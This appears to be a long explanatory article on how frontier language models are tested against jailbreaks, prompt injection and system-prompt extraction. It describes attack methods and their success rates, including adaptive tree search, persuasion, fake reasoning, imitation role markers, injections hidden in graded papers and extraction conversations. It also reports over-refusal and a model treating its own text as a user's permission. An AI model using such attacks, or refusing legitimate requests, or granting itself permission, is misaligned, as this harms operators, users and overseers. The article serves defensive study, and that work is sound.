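OpenAI's jailbreak test addresses part of this problem. It uses a fixed set of difficult prompts written by attacking models, half of them from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of the prompts, depending on the category, with its lowest score in cybersecurity. Even if every failure in that category came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra would still have refused 83% of that attacker's prompts, so its resistance to jailbreaks evidently extends beyond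 the attackers it trained against.

GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse on the same prompts. It refused 59.0% in the cybersecurity category and only 5.8% in one of the two biology categories. OpenAI expected low scores, because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models, and it ran the test without the additional safeguards that protect its products. But the results show that a model can resist almost all of GPT-Red's direct injections and remain weak against jailbreaks, so an operator can't infer one kind of robustness from the other.

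OpenAI's direct injection scores for GPT-5.6 and Astra come only from GPT-Red's attacks. TechRepublic points out that independent tests are needed to show how well such results transfer to other applications. The kitchen shop would learn more about its refund rule from a test with an unfamiliar attacker, several messages per attack and separate results for each scenario than from a more precise version of the existing score.

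Any such test should also measure over-refusal. OpenAI acknowledges that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse even legitimate requests. A shop assistant with the same tendency might enforce the $50 limit but also turn away customers who are owed $45.

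## An independent test of user-typed attacks on Claude models

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) ran a large outside test of user-typed attacks on Anthropic's Claude models, reported in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). Franco tried to get harmful help from Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. The attacks were jailbreaks aimed at the models' training, with no operator's system prompt to override, so their success rates are not rates of direct prompt injection.

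### How the test worked

Franco started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from insults to cybersecurity and child safety. An attacking model that would not refuse such requests turned them into messages and sent them to Claude. The attacking model could read Claude's replies but had no access to Claude's internal workings.

The attacks belonged to four families. In tree search, the attacker tried several versions of a request and developed the ones that got the most promising replies. In iterative refinement, it revised a single version after each refusal. One-shot persuasion reworded the request once, without feedback. Fixed disguises applied a ready-made transformation to the request.

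Franco's definition of one attempt depends on the attack family. A persuasion attempt is a single message, but a tree-search attempt is a whole search run for one request. The success rates for the adaptive families are therefore closer to the chance of success per goal than per message, and they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's rates for single attempts.

While the attack ran, a scoring model flagged replies that looked harmful. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed the flagged replies, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful. This removes many false alarms, but harmful replies that the scoring model missed were never reviewed, so Franco treats the rates as lower bounds.

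### Success rates by model and family

| Family of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (partial) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Only the bottom row compares the three models fairly overall, because all three faced those two families in full. Fable 5 did best and Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst.

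Franco concludes that the models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. That is true for an attacker who would accept any of thousands of harmful answers. An attacker with one particular goal would fail, on average, more than nine times in ten with a single tree search against any of these models. But success rates varied widely by topic. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 45.6% of the time for requests about psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, where attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time, and Fable 5 on misinformation, at 21.7%.

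The fixed disguises almost always failed. Franco tried six of them on every request, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. Against Opus 4.8, they succeeded 80 times, so they worked for at most about 1% of requests, compared with 8.5% for tree search. A test that used only a fixed list of old tricks would have made Opus 4.8 look much safer than it is.

The iterative refinement results are less complete. The campaign covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a software fault stopped it midway. Franco gave up on it for Fable 5.1 because of the cost. The 177 jailbreaks found for Fable 5 are a lower bound on the number a full campaign would have found. Franco describes the 4.70% rate as a lower bound, but the remaining subcategories could have raised or lowered it.

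The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is also flawed, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacking model. Part of Fable 5.1's higher rate may therefore reflect a better attacker. Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped about equally in every family of attacks, whereas the gap between the two models was far larger for persuasion than for tree search. His argument is suggestive, but a better attacker might well help most with persuasion, where it sends only one message and gets no feedback to correct it. Franco accepts that the size of the gap is uncertain and defends only its direction. He has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question.

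### Refusing to answer and resisting an attack

Fable 5 scored well overall partly because it often returned nothing. It gave a non-empty reply to 56.1% of the tree search and persuasion attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. An empty reply can't be harmful, so Franco recalculated the rates using only attempts that got a non-empty reply.

| Success rate among answered attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
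|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Under tree search, Fable 5 loses nearly all its advantage over Opus 4.8. Under persuasion, it remains far ahead of both other models.

Franco interprets an empty reply as the model declining to engage. However, Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. If they were active during the test, they could account for some of the empty replies and for Fable 5's low rate in cybersecurity (0.6% under tree search, compared with 11.4% for Opus 4.8). The figures would then describe the model and its classifiers together.

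An operator may accept empty replies to requests for ransomware, but a shop would not want a customer asking about a cracked kettle to get one. Franco sent only harmful requests, so the test can't measure how often the same caution would block legitimate ones.

### How much the judges matter

The study's first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used three judges and a majority vote. One judge confirmed 99–100% of the replies it saw as jailbreaks, so a reply effectively needed only one more vote to count as one. AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026) reports that version's highest success rates as 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5. With the new panel, these rates fell to 8.5% and 5.0%.

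The five new judges also disagree a good deal. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 20.0% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four found between 58.3% and 66.5% harmful. Given these totals, Gemini must have voted "not harmful" on more than half of the confirmed jailbreaks while the other four judges all voted "harmful".

Fable 5 has the lowest rate however many votes Franco requires. Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, but better if three or more are required. This reversal and the change of attacker make the claim that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Opus 4.8 weaker than the table suggests.

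Nobody has checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale. Franco read a sample of persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 that all five judges had confirmed, and about a fifth of the replies began like refusals or warnings before supplying what the attacker wanted. In one, the model called the request emotional abuse and then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Franco counts this as a jailbreak, which is defensible, but the same list could help someone who is being manipulated. Psychological manipulation is also the topic on which Fable 5.1 scored worst.

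The rates also give every confirmed jailbreak the same weight, whether the model wrote an insult or helped with malware. Anthropic notes, in presenting a draft severity scale, that the field has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is.

### What carries over to an operator's rules

Fable 5.1's overall rate of 8.19% measures jailbreaks, not how often a customer could break the kitchen shop's $50 refund limit. Franco's attacks exploited uncertainty about which requests are harmful. A compliance team and a fraudster may ask similar questions about fraud, and the successful attacks often supplied a respectable reason for asking. The refund limit is a single explicit rule, which may be easier for a model to apply. But Anthropic has never trained its models on this shop's limit, whereas it has trained them to refuse help with ransomware. The jailbreak rate could therefore be higher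 or lower than the rate for direct injection, and OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that the two can differ greatly.

The study is more directly relevant to the risk that someone will use the shop's assistant to get harmful help, though a live product may do better than the bare model. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, improved the handling of harmful requests compared with the API without a system prompt. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says updates to the same prompt largely fixed problems in some areas of child safety. Child safety was also Fable 5's weakest category under tree search in Franco's test, at 10.2%. A shop that builds on the API would have to include similar instructions in its own system prompt.

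Franco's lesson about updates also applies to direct injection. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of tree search on child safety fell by almost half, while the rate for persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. Even allowing for the different attacker, an operator can't assume that a new version resists every attack as well as the old one did. The shop should retest its refund rule with an adaptive attacker whenever it changes models.

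### What Anthropic, Google and xAI report

OpenAI publishes a separate success rate for direct injection. Anthropic organizes its injection results around agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one system card, Anthropic divides the tests under "Prompt injection risk within agentic systems" into external red teaming, a live bug bounty, coding, computer use and browser use, with no heading for direct injection. In coding and browsing, the hostile text usually comes from a file or a web page, so those results mainly concern indirect injection.

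The summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card follows the same pattern. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the testing company that also evaluated Astra. The summary gives no separate rate for users who try to override an operator's prompt. Anthropic has since released newer models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section review of their system card, lists the injection section as "Prompt Injection in Agentic Systems", so Anthropic's framing has not changed.

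Google's published work also focuses on other attacks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on robustness to jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm. Google DeepMind's main paper on injection, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), covers indirect injection. Neither a jailbreak rate nor an indirect injection rate would measure how well Gemini keeps to the shop's refund limit when a customer argues with it.

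The developer xAI has used a closer test, a hijacking benchmark described in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). Malicious tools and users try to pull the model away from the task in its system prompt, and the users' attempts are direct injection. But a single rate covering both tools and users would not show which caused the failures, and OpenAI's results show that failure rates for the two can differ widely.

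*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes an independent Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 indirect injection attacks on 13 frontier models. At least some attacks succeeded against every model. An equally broad contest for direct injection would help operators choose between Claude, Gemini and GPT.

### Injections aimed at AI graders

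Two other outside tests fall between direct and indirect injection. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions hidden in a paper would raise the mark a model gave it. The test used 72 student papers and 72 longer professional ones. Each model graded every paper ten times without an injection and ten times under each of six injection conditions, which varied the injection's length and its place in the paper.

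The injections raised marks by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale, across the frontier models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro). For GPT-4o mini, the average rise was nearly 20 percentage points. GPT-4o mini is both smaller and older than the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of newer training.

Gemini 3 Pro was an exception among the frontier models. Long injections at the beginning or in the middle of the professional papers raised its marks by more than 10 percentage points, while injections at the end had no effect. None of the injections had much effect on Claude Opus 4.5.

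An average rise in marks doesn't show how often an attack succeeded. A rise of 2.6 points could mean that nearly every paper gained a little, or that about one in twenty gained half the available marks. A teacher would probably not notice the first but would have good reason to worry about the second. The frontier models mentioned an injection in only 1.4% of trials, so teachers would also get little warning.

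These injections count as indirect because the instructions arrive inside a document that the model has to assess. But if a student pastes their own essay into a grading website, the student is both the user and the attacker, and the injection is direct. The model should resist in either case, although the study tested only simple injections, none of which adapted to the model's replies.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

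The other test did involve an operator's rules. In February 2026, Irarrázaval gave an AI agent called Fiu an email address and invited readers of the technology forum Hacker News to try to make it reveal a secret file. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about fifteen lines of security instructions. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days, none of them successful. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that by June about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, and Fiu had still not revealed the secret.

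If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% per attempt, with 95% confidence. Counting each person as one trial gives a limit of about 0.15% per person. Both calculations assume that Fiu treated each email afresh, which it didn't. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping emails as probable injection attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around email 500, Fiu noted in its memory that the volume of emails pointed to a coordinated security exercise. Later senders therefore faced an agent that was more likely to treat emails as attacks than the one an ordinary attacker would face.

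That suspicion also had a drawback. When someone sent a screenshot about the agent's success on Hacker News, Fiu thanked them but warned that congratulations could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. An assistant that treats friendly email this way may keep its secret but handle email poorly. The challenge did not measure over-refusal.

The attacks were indirect because they came in emails that the agent read while working, and its instructions told it not to reveal secrets or run commands in response to an email. The shop's task is harder in one respect. A customer typing into its chat is a user, whose requests the assistant is supposed to follow within the operator's limits, so the assistant can't treat everything the customer writes as just information. In other respects, the challenge resembles direct injection more closely than Franco's study does, because the senders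 addressed the assistant themselves and were trying to defeat a rule that its operator had written.

Most senders made a single attempt or sent several variations at once. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged twenty emails with the agent would be more dangerous, and a smaller model might have failed. Willison takes the result as a sign that training against injection is working, but still advises against deploying a system where one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

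## Why a user's text can still be taken for authority

None of these tests shows why a model trained to rank its instructions sometimes gives a customer's message the same authority as the shop's. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer who wrote a passage mainly from how it sounds, even when the role marker indicates someone else. Through this "role confusion," as they call it, text that imitates a more trusted role gains that role's authority.

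The measurements support a narrower claim than the one in TWiT's *Tokens in the Stream* (2026), which calls language models "inherently insecure" and prompt injection "possibly unsolvable". It is the page for an August episode of the computer security podcast Security Now that discussed research on roles.

### Measuring the role a model perceives

A model's output can't show whether the model mistook one speaker for another or identified the speaker correctly and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore examined activations, the numbers a model computes for each token as it reads. They took neutral passages from the web and put each inside the markers for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a token's activations which role's markers surrounded it. Because the passages were the same for every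 role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

Next, they applied the probe to a gpt-oss-20b conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the probe put the average probability that the model's reasoning was reasoning at 85%. With no markers, it was 83%. When they marked the whole conversation as user text, it was still 85%, and the probability that the reasoning was user text was only 2%. Style alone had the same internal effect as the markers, and outweighed them when the two conflicted.

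The pattern held in four open models. When Ye and colleagues marked users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output, the probes still gave those messages a 76–88% probability of being user text.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model could learn to judge a text's role by its style instead of its role markers. In ordinary training data, the two nearly always agree, so a model that relies on either one gets the right answer. Training therefore gives the model little reason to prefer the markers, and an attacker can exploit this by writing text in which the two conflict.

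Position in the input is another cue. Ye and colleagues found that text looked less like system text to the model the further it was from the start of the input, and that inserting system markers made no difference. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found a similar pattern in the behavior of 14 open models. When two lines in one system message conflicted, the models followed the second only 11–36% of the time. A refund rule at the end of a long system prompt may therefore carry less weight than one near the top.

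Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. In a June 2026 write-up of their paper, Ye and colleagues point to cases where Claude wrote something that sounded like a user's command and later treated it as a real one. This is dangerous for an agent that needs a user's permission to act, because it can end up giving itself permission.

### From misperception to compliance

To test whether role confusion makes attacks succeed, Ye and colleagues added imitation reasoning to 313 harmful requests from a standard jailbreak test. They sent these as user messages to six OpenAI models from 2025. Success rates rose from between 0% and 4% to about 60% on average. OpenAI's Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks, which GPT-5.6 Sol now mostly resists, belong to the same broad class.

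Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% compared with 63%), so the argument evidently mattered little. Style mattered a great deal, since the success rate fell from 61% to 10% when another model rewrote the imitation reasoning to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style. The probe's score also predicted whether an attack would succeed before the model began its reply. The success rate was 9% in the lowest-scoring group of attacks and 90% in the highest.

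These were jailbreaks, with no operator's rule to override. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) comes closer to the shop's problem. It measures how much injected text resembled system text to two newer open models, and reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For successful attacks it was 0.82 on one model and 0.80 on the other, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed attacks. Resembling system text therefore seems to help an attack succeed. But a measure of how far the model's attention had shifted from its original task identified successful attacks better (0.95 and 0.89), so role confusion is probably only part of the explanation.

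A model can also comply with an attack even when the attack is detectable in its internal state. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models a customer service role and sent them user-typed attacks. In the main test model, a probe could distinguish attacks from ordinary questions from the first layer onward. The researchers then took runs in which a model was complying and replaced its internal state at one layer with the average state from runs in which it had resisted. This had almost no effect in the early layers, but at the most responsive later layer it made the model resist in 77–92% of the runs. On four public collections of attacks, the highest rate for any layer was lower, between about 12% and 70%.

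This suggests that a model could identify roles more accurately and still fail to act on them. It doesn't rule out role confusion, because a model might detect suspicious wording without detecting that a user wrote it.

### One channel for instructions and data

Security Now host Steve Gibson traces the problem to the input format. According to TWiT's *Can AI Ever Be Secure*, he explained that models process commands and outside data as a single stream of tokens with only lightweight role labels, which is a fair description of the input.

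If the software is properly configured, a customer can't forge a role marker, because typing its characters produces only ordinary text tokens. Edelman and colleagues point out that even a two-layer network could identify every speaker by looking back to the last genuine marker. However, the model doesn't rely on these markers consistently.

They tested this with text in tool results that imitated both the style of a user's message and the markers around one. In their own set of harmless office and household tasks, the imitation worked more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. In part of AgentDojo, a public test of injection against agents, Claude Opus 5 carried out malicious tasks at nearly the same rate whether they came from the user (28.6%) or the imitation (29.7%). These attacks were indirect, and the testers allowed any text into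 the tool results, whereas a real tool might filter some of it out.

Laddha and colleagues found that a written label can matter more than a message's role, even with no attacker involved. They sent an operator's instruction either in the real system message or as user text labeled as the operator's policy. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to save a file, the instruction prevailed less often in the system message than in the labeled user text, by 6 to 49 percentage points depending on the model and whether it reasoned first.

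Even a difference in language can help a model tell instructions apart. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models obeyed the higher-ranking instruction more often when the two conflicting instructions were in different languages. The gain averaged only 3 percentage points and was smallest for GPT models, which suggests that models that have learned the hierarchy better depend less on such cues.

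Ye and colleagues go further and write that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, give a reason to doubt a claim that strong. They presented two small open models with the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a text to summarize. A probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when quotation marks and other visible features didn't help. This shows that the models represent the difference between an instruction and a mention of one, but not that they respect role markers, because both versions were in user messages.

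### What users are allowed to change

Some apparent failures stem more from unclear rules than from the model mistaking who wrote the text. By design, the instruction hierarchy lets users decide much of what the model does, and system prompts don't always specify where that freedom ends.

Suppose a customer receives two cracked kettles that cost $45 each. The system prompt allows refunds of up to $50 but doesn't say whether the limit applies to each item or to the whole order. If the assistant refunds $90, one grader might record a broken rule and another might record good service. Identifying more accurately who wrote each part of the conversation would not settle whether the refund was allowed.

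The assistant also depends on customers for facts. In OpenAI's example, someone tells a support agent that an earlier refund never arrived. That message doesn't challenge any instruction, but if it is false, the assistant may pay twice. OpenAI argues that filters often miss well-developed attacks because spotting one becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Ambiguity may also account for some low scores in tests of the hierarchy. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts between system and user instructions about language, format and style. The models followed the system instruction in 10% to 96% of conflicts, although they almost always followed the same instructions when there was no conflict. Users reasonably expect some control over format, so a model that follows the user may be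 treating the operator's preference as a default that users can override.

That can't explain the worst results. Llama-3.1-8B followed an instruction 29 percentage points less often when it was in the system message, the place reserved for the operator, than when it came first in a user message containing both instructions. In the newer Gemma 4 family, the system message had almost no effect on the smallest model but added 45 points for the 31-billion-parameter one.

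A human assistant who wasn't sure about the two kettles could ask a supervisor, but models seldom even mention that they have noticed a conflict. Laddha and colleagues found signs of a model acknowledging the conflict in at most 2.9% of replies to two conflicting instructions.

### Inputs that training did not cover

Adaptive attackers benefit from all these weaknesses because they can keep searching until they find a case the model's training missed. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, asked whether defenses teach models to distinguish roles or only to memorize known triggers. A model that has only memorized triggers can do just as well on a test made up of familiar attacks.

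Edelman and colleagues demonstrated the difference by fine-tuning one version of Qwen3.5-27B to resist text that imitated another role's content, and another to resist imitation markers. Each did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on, so a tester who used only those would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. But training on imitation markers gave no protection against imitation content, and training on content helped only slightly with a few kinds of marker.

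Ye and colleagues cite 2025 research by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers succeeded almost 100% of the time against models with near-perfect scores on standard injection tests. Those were late-2025 models, so we can infer little from this figure about current ones. Like Franco's results, it shows how misleading a fixed test can be.

### Is the flaw permanent?

The most formal argument for permanence comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They consider control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool. Let C(s, u) be the model's control decision given system prompt s and user text u. Their security property requires that

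C(s, u) = C(s, u′) whenever u and u′ mean the same thing.

Rewording a request, or adding meaningless characters to it, should therefore never change the decision. Pant and colleagues argue that no model of the usual design can guarantee this. The user's text necessarily enters the calculation that produces the decision. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart from the model's internal representations is

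½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Some error is therefore unavoidable if they overlap at all. Finally, people can express a request in a practically unlimited number of ways, while training covers a finite number, so good behavior in training guarantees nothing about the rest.

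The proof shows less than the paper's title suggests. Pant and colleagues assume but do not prove that the distributions overlap in the parts of the model that matter. The point about finite training is correct, but it applies to almost anything a neural network learns. It shows that a guarantee is missing but doesn't show that a successful attack exists. In their own small test, two older open models refused all five known attack techniques.

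The property also differs from what an operator needs, because an assistant that paid $80 to every customer who asked, however they worded the request, would fully satisfy it.

GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded only about 0.01% of the time, so a model can evidently receive privileged text and untrusted input through the same channel without failing often. That rate is hard to reconcile with the stronger versions of the claim that models can't distinguish the two, which Willison (2026) thought the role confusion paper confirmed.

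Ye and colleagues acknowledge in their June write-up that the leading closed models now mostly resist imitation reasoning, but they suggest that these models have learned to reject text that doesn't sound like their own thinking. If so, the models still rely on style, and a better imitation might work. This is a conjecture, because the probes need access to activations and the researchers tested only open models.

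Edelman and colleagues' results give it some support. OpenAI had begun training production models with GPT-Red or an earlier version of it before releasing GPT-5.4, yet GPT-5.4 still accepted imitation user messages in tool results more than 95% of the time. The tests did not include GPT-5.6 or Astra. Edelman and colleagues concede that future training may eliminate their attack, but they consider it brittle to keep adding special cases to the training data.

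The claim that the flaw is architectural is therefore more convincing than the claim that it is permanent. Pant and colleagues compare injection to buffer overflows, attacks in which data written to a computer's memory ends up running as code. Layered defenses contained those attacks over about three decades, although most computers still keep code and data in the same memory. This precedent suggests that fixing injection is possible but will take a long time.

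A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee safety. A 0.01% rate may be acceptable if a failure reveals the store-credit instruction to a customer, but not if the model can make unlimited payments. Pant and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover payment software that enforces the $50 limit, because the model doesn't make the final decision.

### Stronger separation of roles

Researchers have also tried to build the separation into the model. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Stream LLMs* by giving the system prompt, the user's text and the assistant's reply separate streams that the model processes in parallel. Every token carries a learned signal identifying its stream. They compared this design with ordinary single-stream models trained on the same data, without training either kind to resist attacks.

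| Test and model | Attack success, one stream | Attack success, separate streams |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust (direct), Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 54.8% |
| Tensor Trust (direct), Qwen3-4B | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Gandalf (direct), Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Gandalf (direct), Qwen3-4B | 98.8% | 95.7% |
| StruQ-ID (indirect), Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 42.2% |
| StruQ-ID (indirect), Qwen3-4B | 80.7% | 41.9% |

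Separation helped considerably on Tensor Trust and even more against indirect injection. It barely helped on Gandalf, where an attacker can keep trying to extract one hidden secret. The streams can still influence each other, which is necessary for the assistant to answer the customer. A separated model would still need training on the hierarchy, because identifying the customer's words doesn't determine which of the customer's requests to grant. These were small models with little training, and the design might do better or worse at the scale of a commercial model.

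Other designs add a role signal to each token without splitting the streams. Edelman and colleagues note that these designs have also improved resistance to injection, but that their developers haven't tested them against imitation markers.

*AI Patching Shortcomings* (2026), a follow-up episode of TWiT's Security Now, raised the idea of adding unpredictable codes to role markers. This would make the markers harder to imitate, but users already can't produce genuine ones. The codes would help only if models learned to check them and to disregard a convincing style when the codes were missing.

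Edelman and colleagues propose a detector that compares each message's true role, which the surrounding software records, with a probe's estimate of the role the model assigns to it. If the two differ, the system can flag the message before the model acts on it. In their tests, the probe separated clean tool results from successful imitations almost perfectly, although its training data contained no attacks. An operator would need access to the model's activations, or a provider willing to run the probe, and would have to adapt the probe to user messages that pass for system text. The detector catches only mistaken roles, so it would not flag a customer who lied about a missing refund while writing as an ordinary customer.

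## Just Ask: recovering hidden prompts from frontier models

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI model. Within days, Kevin Liu, a computer science student at Stanford, got it to output its hidden instructions. According to The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*, these included the chatbot's code name, Sydney, and a rule against revealing it. The chatbot also disclosed its rule for handling requests to see the rules, which was that Sydney "declines it as they are confidential and permanent" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

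At first, nobody outside Microsoft could be sure the text was real. Language models often invent plausible documents, and The Decoder warned that this one might be invented or out of date. A second user then replicated Liu's result, and Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules and the code name were genuine, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. Attackers rarely get such confirmation, so researchers studying prompt extraction have to show that the text a model produced matches a real prompt.

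### Checking a prompt that nobody has published

One way to check whether an extracted prompt is real is to repeat the attack. Real instructions should come out much the same each time, while invented ones will probably vary. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) trained a small model to estimate from this agreement how much of the true prompt an answer contained. When they tested it on prompts they already knew, its high-confidence guesses were correct more than 90% of the time on most of the models they attacked.

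*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, January 2026, revised June 2026) used agreement to check extractions from newer models. Its automated system tries questions on a model and learns from the answers, with up to 20 attempts per model. The 41 target models came out between December 2024 and January 2026. Twelve were closed commercial models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, 23 had openly downloadable weights, and six were community adaptations of other models.

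To compare two answers, Zheng and colleagues used an OpenAI model that turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. If **a** and **b** are the lists for two answers, their similarity is

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The consistency score averages two of these similarities, one between answers to the same kind of question and one between answers to different kinds. Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the score was at least 0.7.

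All 41 models passed, but the cutoff was just below the lowest score, 0.715. Only 37 models would have passed at a cutoff of 0.75, 30 at 0.80, and 19 at 0.85. GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 0.828, would have failed at 0.85, while Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.874, would still have passed.

### What the models disclosed

The 100% success rate covers all 41 models, but only Grok produced actual prompt text, including its formatting tags. Twelve others described specific rules and priorities in detail. The remaining 28 gave a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless.

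Many of those 28 may not have had a hidden prompt to disclose. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' APIs, rather than through finished applications. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps start every conversation with a system prompt, but updates to it don't apply to the API. When the automated system questioned Claude Opus 4.5, the model described its identity and principles but denied, perhaps truthfully, having a document it could quote.

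A model without a system prompt can still describe itself consistently, because it learned how to behave during training. Its answers would then earn a high consistency score. Running the same questions on a model known to have no prompt would show how much of the consistency comes from training.

Wrong answers about the developer also suggest that some of the "recovered" text came from training data and not from a prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named a company other than their own as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one. Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, claimed to be a DeepSeek or OpenAI model in response to most kinds of question, yet Zheng and colleagues still count it as a successful extraction, with a score of 0.770. They attribute the confusion to training on other companies' model outputs, which is plausible.

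Recovering the prompt took an average of 4.8 conversational turns for closed models, 2.4 for open ones and 1.3 for the community adaptations. A single request was enough for 33 models, while eight needed a longer conversation. Zheng and colleagues describe those eight as mainly GPT models, but their full results show only one GPT model in the group, GPT-5.2-Codex. The rest are from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and other developers.

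In one conversation, GPT-5.2-Codex resisted extraction for 11 turns, then produced a "fictional template" that, according to Zheng and colleagues, mirrors the structure of real system prompts. Nobody can tell how much of the template is invented without seeing the real prompt.

### Comparisons with known prompts

Zheng and colleagues also compared some extractions with a known text, which is much better evidence than agreement alone.

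| Target | Source of the known text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one component | The installed software | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI's published prompt | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI | Public source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI | Public source code | 0.67 |
| Four frontier models | Prompts written for the test | 0.60–0.79 |

Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are coding agents that run on the user's computer. They certainly have system prompts, and the first three rows show that a model can reproduce most of the meaning of such a prompt through conversation. Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026, which allowed another check. *System Prompt Open* (2026), an online gallery by the same team, reports that its January extractions matched the leaked source at 85–95% accuracy. However, one extraction lacked two sections, and another included explanations not in the source. An attacker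 without the source would not have known which parts to trust.

These were also easy targets. Claude Code disclosed its main prompt as soon as someone asked, and xAI had already published Grok's. Success against them doesn't show whether extraction would work against an operator trying to keep a prompt secret.

In the tests on four frontier models, some of the prompts included an instruction not to disclose them. Without such an instruction, the average similarity between the recovered and original prompts was 0.719. A short request for confidentiality reduced it to 0.676, and a long one describing known kinds of attack reduced it to 0.587. Zheng and colleagues conclude that no instruction gave complete protection, since similarity stayed above 0.5 for every model.

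But they had built these prompts from each model's self-descriptions in the earlier test. A model could therefore score well by describing its usual behavior, without revealing anything from the prompt. Interpreting a score of 0.587 requires knowing what the same model scores without the prompt. If it scored 0.55 without it, the long instruction would have protected almost everything.

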